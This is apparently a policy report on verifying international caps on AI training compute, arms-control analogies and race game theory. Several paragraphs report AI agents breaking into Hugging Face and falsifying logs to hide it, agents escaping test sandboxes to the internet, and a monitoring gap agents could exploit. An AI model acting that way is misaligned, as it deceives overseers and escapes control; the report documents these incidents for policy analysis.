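The level of the cap therefore determines how quickly inspectors have to notice a violation. A data centre with 100,000 Ironwoods would need about four months to reach 10^27 FLOP, so monthly visits might catch it. The same site could pass 10^24 in an afternoon, so a ban at that level requires continuous monitoring of every large site. *AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause treaty around the time needed to exceed the cap, following the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb.

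### Finding the chips

Verification would start with the supply chain, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Eichengreen and colleagues note that each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German company. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip manufacturing is already starting to limit how fast companies can add computing power.

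China is building its own chip supply chain, but its output is still small. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Much of the necessary information already exists in sales and tax records. Tracking devices are less advanced. According to AI Central, the Chip Security Act of March 2026 was a bill that proposed embedding tracking technology. Scher and colleagues think manufacturers could add some tracking to existing chips through software updates, but an owner could decline the update, and a determined government could probably defeat the tracking.

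The larger difficulty is the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and those chips may not appear in any reliable record. Suppose a register missed only 1 per cent of American production in 2026, or about 69,000 chips, and that a B300 is about as fast as an Ironwood. Together, the missing chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours, but they would need six months to reach 10^27. A supply-chain census might therefore be accurate enough to enforce a cap near today's frontier, but not nearly accurate enough to enforce the MIRI ceiling.

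### Registering large clusters

The MIRI draft would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored buildings. The table shows when Scher and colleagues expect states to have registered clusters of different sizes, how long they estimate each cluster would take to reach the ceiling, and how much power the chips alone would draw at 700 watts each.

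| Cluster size in H100s | Power for the chips | Expected registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 | 2 years |

Clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer are expected to be registered at about the time a banned run could finish, or slightly before, which leaves no margin for error. These dates are forecasts, and no government has tried such a census. The draft gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but its authors expect that finding the smallest ones will take until the second year.

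Large data centers are easy to find because satellites can detect their substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think detection becomes hard below 100. To find clusters that small, governments would depend on sales records, informers and the owners' honesty.

A state could also protect its own secret project from the domestic officials who are supposed to find it. A smaller group might try to link several clusters, each below the limit. The draft forbids this and restricts research into training across scattered sites, but the ban becomes harder to enforce as the clusters get smaller.

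### Establishing what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can rule out violations by some clusters by calculating the most computation the chips could have done. At its rated 8-bit speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 8.5 × 10^23 operations in five days. If inspectors confirm that it ran for only five days, it cannot have exceeded the 10^24 ceiling by itself, whatever the workload. Most data centres run all year, however, so inspectors would usually have to find out whether the work was training or inference.

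Training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could watch network traffic or require cables too slow for large-scale training. They could compare power use with what the operator declares. They could also ask the operator to log its work, then rerun random parts of that work to see whether the results match.

Suppose an operator secretly uses 5 per cent of its capacity for training and hides this by falsifying 5 per cent of its log entries. If rerunning a false entry always exposes it, 60 random reruns have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent of the entries are false, that chance falls to 45 per cent, and inspectors need about 300 reruns to raise it back to 95 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of capacity is 1,000 chips, enough to pass the MIRI ceiling in 12 days on MIRI's assumptions.

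Most of these methods still need work. The neatest solution would be a tamper-resistant mechanism on each chip that reports what the chip is doing. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that a version secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, though a less secure one might be ready within months. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress and still thought the secure version would take two to five years. They expected that engineers could fit it to existing chips in another one to two years, provided governments had already located those chips. After the October 2026 paper, Fithian said that verification tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become reliable.

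Until then, the MIRI draft would put inspectors and cameras in the data centres and require any chips they could not monitor to stay switched off. This would be expensive for the owners, but it would not require any new invention.

Inspectors might still mistake training for inference. In some newer methods, a model spends much of its training time generating answers, which is inference, and then learns from the best ones. A limit on training also comes too late if a dangerous model already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then have to focus on controlling inference. Scher and colleagues think inference would be harder to monitor than training, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do.

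### Inspecting doubtful cases

Some suspicions will concern undeclared sites. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

These inspections have a serious flaw. Both council members must approve each one, so the United States and China could each veto visits to their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Negotiators could easily copy that rule into a draft, but the two governments might then be less willing to sign.

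AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors inside the companies permanently, which it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. They could also use AI agents to search company data for signs of a violation. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) similarly claims that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

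Permanent inspectors would be hard to deceive about a large run, and governments could send them without waiting for new chips. But the inspectors would see a company's most valuable methods and any work it does for its country's armed forces. This is the transparency–security trade-off that made Britain refuse inspectors between the wars. Inspectors from the company's own country would be less of a threat but would do less to reassure the rival.

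Employees may reveal violations that monitoring equipment cannot detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when some disappear into a secret project. Their draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Defectors helped expose the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, but only after the programmes had been running for years, whereas a banned training run could be over in days.

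## How far has AI restraint gone without a binding agreement?

No government has agreed to cap training runs or to admit the inspectors a cap would require. In 2026, restraint came mostly from companies, which paused some of their training and signed one voluntary accord. The US and Chinese governments also began to talk, but mainly about accidents and military uses of AI, and hardly at all about how fast to build it.

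### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI afterwards stopped some of its training, and did so again in September. Anthropic, one of its main American competitors, suspended some work over the summer.

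| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently, break-ins by its own models during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

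Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety. Anthropic described its own measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The pauses look more like an airline grounding its aircraft after a fault than an arms-control gesture. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted test environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training after repairing the flaws. The 11-day pause was also short for this kind of work, since it would lengthen a five-month training run by only about 7 per cent.

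Each company had its own incidents to deal with, which is enough to explain why they paused so close together. Neither is known to have paused because the other did.

A rival would have had trouble confirming OpenAI's September pause in training. The dates come from OpenAI, which announced on 23 October that it had resumed three weeks earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A data centre that stops training can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, so it may look just as busy from outside.

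Two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

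In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

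Anthropic's new condition for pausing depends on whether competitors are behind, whereas the 1958 test moratorium depended on whether other countries also stopped. If two companies were level and both followed this rule, neither would pause. The old pledge was more demanding, but a competitor could have kept training and overtaken Anthropic while it waited. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge in that situation, and therefore how much restraint it gave up by revising it.

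### Amodei's proposal and Altman's answer

In September Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, an idea that AI company employees had raised in their July letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies were improving their models faster than they could learn to prevent harm. He worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents could do far more damage than the one in July. He didn't want a halt, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

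Amodei wanted every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, check whether it followed its own safety practices, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Eventually, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. This is the closest AI companies have come in 2026 to reciprocal unilateral measures. Altman agreed in general terms that the industry should pace itself, but his promise was about openness and did not commit OpenAI to slow its training.

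Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker restraint, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

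Companies find it harder to agree on limits than to copy each other's safety measures. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He was presumably referring to competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to produce less. Putting an understanding in writing usually makes it firmer between states, but companies that do so might also create evidence for a lawsuit.

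Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a rule that holds everyone back, as the United States did when it proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964. That gives Amodei's competitors a reason to look carefully at the terms. It doesn't show that he was insincere, and letting outsiders into the company has real drawbacks.

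By November Amodei was asking for legislation. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for an AI law and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the idea of leading by example. He objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and so encourages others to race too. He argues that if even the best company's safeguards are inadequate, getting everyone to copy them doesn't justify a faster race.

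### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Each company should also have an outside auditor and a review by an independent board committee. None of the four layers limits how large a model a company may train or how soon.

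When the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks makes an agreement with a company, the law requires the terms to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a critic who had worked for the committee, applies the same test to the accord. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. Any government lawyer would strike out both words, the critic argues, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of its "self-policing aspect".

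The companies made more specific commitments when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the deadlines made the accord more precise and the auditors would give a third party some role, but the companies still have no legal obligation.

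Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable when each company hires its own auditor.

The accord has one advantage over a pause by a single company. A signatory that spends time and money on controls can expect its main American competitors to have made the same promise, but no Chinese company signed.

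### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

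These arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country and include no means of verification or enforcement, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks. The article classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline can be valuable even while both governments are still rapidly building weapons.

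The AI channel may be harder to operate, because the governments will often not know about an incident until a company tells them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He also thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

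In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. If they do, each may learn something about the other's safety methods, but probably little about its most capable unreleased models.

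Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his account leaves the scope of the promise uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but probably not the second.

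VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Beijing had publicly endorsed the general idea in September, when its account of the earlier summit said that humans must keep AI under control. In 2024 the two countries had also agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new understanding, as TechRadar points out in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

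Even a binding agreement would be difficult to monitor. Satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program chose a target, and a software change can remove the officer's role without changing how the weapon looks. An officer may also be present but decide little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

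Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What the two governments think of slowing down

Trump has been fairly clear that he doesn't want to slow AI development. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump played down calls for his administration to intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

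Beijing's response to Amodei was hostile but less direct. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He did not say whether China would ever agree to slow down, but China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

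Part of the quarrel was about Amodei's terms, which had China cooperating on pacing while the United States continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also limits the computing power China can get. The United States tightened those limits again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met.

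These statements fit either deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, since a government that feared slowing down alone would also want to sound determined. Trump's promise of guardrails slightly favours the prisoner's dilemma interpretation, but it is too vague to be strong evidence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

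### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for restraint requires no agreement between governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

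Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would fear a rival that was close to building superintelligence. The rival might control it and become overwhelmingly powerful, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give the state a reason to interfere, which it could do first by spying on the project and secretly damaging the training run, then by launching open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. A government that expected this response would have less reason to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the threat already exists, whether or not anyone has announced it.

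This is a form of tacit coordination, but the threat is much more dangerous than the one behind the test moratorium. In 1960 a government that suspected cheating could resume its own tests, whereas here it would have to attack another country's property. The MIRI draft has a similar provision, but it at least defines a violation in writing.

Without a definition, a state has to judge for itself when a rival's project has gone too far. "Seeking dominance through AI" is not the kind of simple limit that Schelling recommended for unwritten restraint. Suppose that 5 of every 100 large AI projects are real attempts at dominance, and that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 per cent of them but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. They would flag about 14 projects, of which nine or ten would be harmless, so a government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about two-thirds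 of the time. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the false alarms, but a real attempt might succeed in the meantime.

An attack on a rival's data centre might not achieve much, because a company can keep copies of a model in several places. Destroying one site could delay a project by only a few weeks or months. States that feared sabotage would also have a reason to hide their data centres, spread them out or put them underground, which would make their projects harder for rivals to monitor.

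Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to whether a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project would be credible. A country that threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack has to act only if one happens. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and against a nuclear-armed state it could start the war both sides want to avoid. If leaders on both sides know this, they may not believe the threat, but if they do, each has a reason to strike early, before the other's defences improve.

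Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers and want governments to make clear how they would escalate, to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones, and to build data centres away from cities. The first two would work much better if the governments discussed them, so even a policy that begins with unspoken threats leads to at least some explicit agreement.

No government is known to have adopted the policy, so it has no record to judge. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests one way it could go wrong. If an American company's escaped AI agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials might have taken it for sabotage. The US government could use the new incident channel to explain that it was an accident, but a saboteur would give the same explanation. The logs needed to prove it was an accident might contain secrets the company did not want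 China to see.

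## Which lessons of arms control apply to training runs?

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their threat of sabotage on nuclear deterrence, and much other writing about AI draws on nuclear history. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reports that critics of the comparison object that AI has uses all over the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz thinks the comparison can still help, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but a negotiator would learn little from it about which policies would succeed.

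Writers keep returning to nuclear weapons partly because the record is long. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with only two major ones in other fields since 1945. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit their options. MIRVs are a good precedent for that worry, because the United States had done much of its testing before the SALT talks could have stopped it.

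*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a more limited comparison, which Daley calls "methodological, not strategic". Research on arms control can help governments work out what inspectors could observe and which secrets inspections would reveal, but it can't show that the governments have any reason to agree. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons, and Daley thinks a race for a lasting monopoly in AI might offer no such basis for agreement.

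In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues broadly agree, according to their editors, that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable because breakout would be too easy.

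### Which game are the rivals playing?

In an early model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety precautions move faster, but they alone suffer if something goes wrong. Later models usually treat a disaster as shared, so each rival has a reason to care how carefully the other works.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how much depends on the size of that shared cost. In their model, two countries each choose a cautious pace or a faster, riskier one, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

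(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains from better odds of winning. With illustrative values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, it equals 2.4.

| Shared cost c | Both cautious | It accelerates, rival cautious | Both accelerate | It is cautious, rival accelerates | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 3 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |

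An agreement can also change which game countries are in. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of an AI agreement by how much the first country to break it improves its chance of winning the race. If countries keep chips that they can switch to training overnight, that improvement may be large even under perfect monitoring. Suppose limits built into the chips cut the accelerating country's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent. The gain from accelerating falls from 2.4 to 0.8, so even the lower cost in the table is enough to make the game a stag hunt.

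Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens when the countries choose repeatedly. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can punish cheating later, but the arrival of AGI would end the game. If progress short of AGI pays the same at either pace, their formula implies that the threat of racing in return deters cheating only if

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B)

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a cost of 1, h must be below about 42 per cent. A round here is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has sped up, so slow detection and the approach of AGI both weaken the threat.

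The one-round version of this model rules out deadlock because if both countries accelerate, each still has an even chance of winning and only the risk increases. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online post by a philosophy teacher, allows for deadlock. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing it −4, losing control of the AI −90, and building nothing 0, with each side equally likely to win. Which game the countries are in then depends on how likely the winner is to lose control.

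| Chance of losing control | Game |
|---|---|
| Below about 3% | Deadlock |
| About 3% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 10% | Stag hunt |

The post answers the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so a country whose rival secretly succeeds would have no chance to retaliate. In the model, this fear never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the 10 per cent boundary between the two doesn't depend on how bad losing is. But the worse it would be to lose, the more verification a country needs, even when both would rather stop. If the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, a country in this example should hold back when it is at least 36 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing the race is worth −50 instead of −4, it needs to be 71 per cent confident.

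In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the stag hunt by accepting the assumptions of those who want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and even a controlled one would give a few people enormous power at home. So states should prefer that nobody builds it. They concede that a state might race anyway. If the United States saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if it held back, it would go ahead. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

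Their argument works well against people who expect a sudden, decisive advantage. It has less force with a government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, like electricity. Such a government may see little danger and a lot of money to be made, which would put it closer to deadlock.

The size of one country's lead matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that racing is most tempting when rivals are nearly level. If one is well ahead and fears disaster, it may prefer to pause while the other tries to catch up. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. They cite open letters and polls as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of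 AI, but the model's results depend on how governments see the danger. In the simplest version of the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and cooperation becomes possible only when the accumulated risks are large enough.

In all of these models, fear of a shared disaster makes restraint possible, even though people with different sympathies built them. None of the models can show how much of that fear exists in Washington or Beijing. Public statements from autumn 2026 suggest there is too little fear to support a cap, at least in Washington.

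### What a cap on compute would miss

SALT capped launchers while warheads multiplied. A compute cap would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. The table shows how much compute later developers would need to match a model trained at the limit of a hypothetical treaty banning runs above 10^26 FLOP. Training times are for 10,000 Google Ironwood chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

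| Years after signature | If the need falls threefold a year | Time | If it falls sixfold a year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 125 days | 10^26 | 125 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 42 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 days | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5 days | 4.6 × 10^23 | 14 hours |

After two years, a developer could reach the forbidden level of ability with a ninth to a thirty-sixth of the permitted compute. Inspectors would also have much less time to catch a run of that size. Nuclear arms control has no close parallel. A missile could carry only so many warheads, and each side could watch the other's flight tests, whereas a company can improve its algorithms without outsiders noticing.

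To keep the cap from ever allowing more than twice the original ability, measured in compute, negotiators would have to lower it about every seven and a half months at the threefold rate and every four and a half months at the sixfold rate. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent for each change could not keep up. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change that its executive council recommends takes effect without new ratifications unless a member objects within 90 days. But a single objection sends the change to a full meeting of the members, and in a treaty between two rivals, one objection might be enough to block it.

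The default therefore matters a great deal. If the cap stays fixed until both countries agree to lower it, either can loosen the treaty by refusing. If the cap instead falls on a schedule until both agree to stop, neither can loosen the treaty alone. The schedule could still be wrong. If it assumed a threefold annual rate when the true rate was sixfold, the cap would allow four times too much compute after two years. If the cap fell too quickly, it would ban harmless models and give both countries a reason to leave. The treaty would also need a way to measure the true rate, which companies have good commercial reasons to hide.

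### How far does the comparison hold for monitoring?

In their chapter on arms control in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and inspection would expose too much. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, since checking an advanced AI model would probably reveal its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

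The first half of the objection applies less to a cap on training runs, because a rule against all runs above a certain size doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is military or civilian. Inspectors need to know how much training took place, which they may be able to learn without knowing what it was for. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI and have few links with the rest of the economy. That seems optimistic while companies train their largest models and serve customers on the same kinds of chip, often in the same buildings.

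The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check records of chip use. He argues that if analysts use better AI to examine the records, they will catch more cheating but also learn more about the inspected country's methods. If the country then hides more detail, more doubt will remain, and opponents of the agreement at home will demand further inspections.

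Khrushchev offered three inspections in 1963, and Kennedy wanted seven. Daley recalls that these numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not engineers' calculations. With AI, better chips and logs can reduce the doubt, but leaders would still have to decide how much to accept.

His example would give governments notice of their rivals' training runs without limiting them. He considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, because a government with such notice need not prepare for the worst all the time. He expects a leading country to refuse such an arrangement if it thinks its lead could become permanent. A country that is behind worries that a cap might keep it there. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the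 Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing could see a cap combined with American chip controls in much the same way.

### Can negotiators keep up?

The SALT talks took about thirty months to produce the agreements of 1972. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 twenty-nine months later, in August 2025. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In its table of January 2026, the length of task that a model could complete with a 50 per cent success rate rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later lowered some recent figures by up to 20 per cent, which makes little difference to this comparison.

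A compute cap would have the same problem. In talks as long as SALT's, a cap proposed on the first day would, by the signing, be about 16 times too loose at the threefold rate and 88 times too loose at the sixfold rate.

But talks can go much faster when negotiators have earlier drafts to work from, as they did for the 1963 test ban. Governments could prepare definitions and test inspection methods now, before they know whether they want a cap. They could also write the limit as a formula that refers to the latest measurements, so that they don't have to settle the number until the end.

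Slowing down might not be safer in every respect. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states cannot judge each other's progress, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees the race itself as the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. The Center for American Progress also says that efforts to control AI lack time more than any other resource. If Kreps is right, a pause that left both governments unsure of each other's progress could do harm. Her argument still favours the declarations that Daley describes, since they would reduce this uncertainty whether or not anyone slowed down.

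### Companies and the rush before a deadline

The case for tacit and informal restraint is weaker for training runs than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI companies sell to the public and decide for themselves what to train. Private firms also built American missiles, but the government was their customer and decided how many to buy. Kennedy could stop atmospheric tests by giving an order, whereas a president who promised Beijing a limit on training runs would probably need a law to make companies obey it. An informal agreement would then save less time compared with a treaty than it did in 1963 or 1991, because Congress would have to pass a law anyway.

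*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes war games in which races broke out between companies, between companies with state support, and between states. Companies were especially likely to race when governments left them alone and ignored the risks. The best results came after years of building trust and then treaties with strict verification of both states and firms. Even then, the players usually had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe. The games reflect their designers' assumptions, so they are more useful for identifying possible problems than for predicting outcomes.

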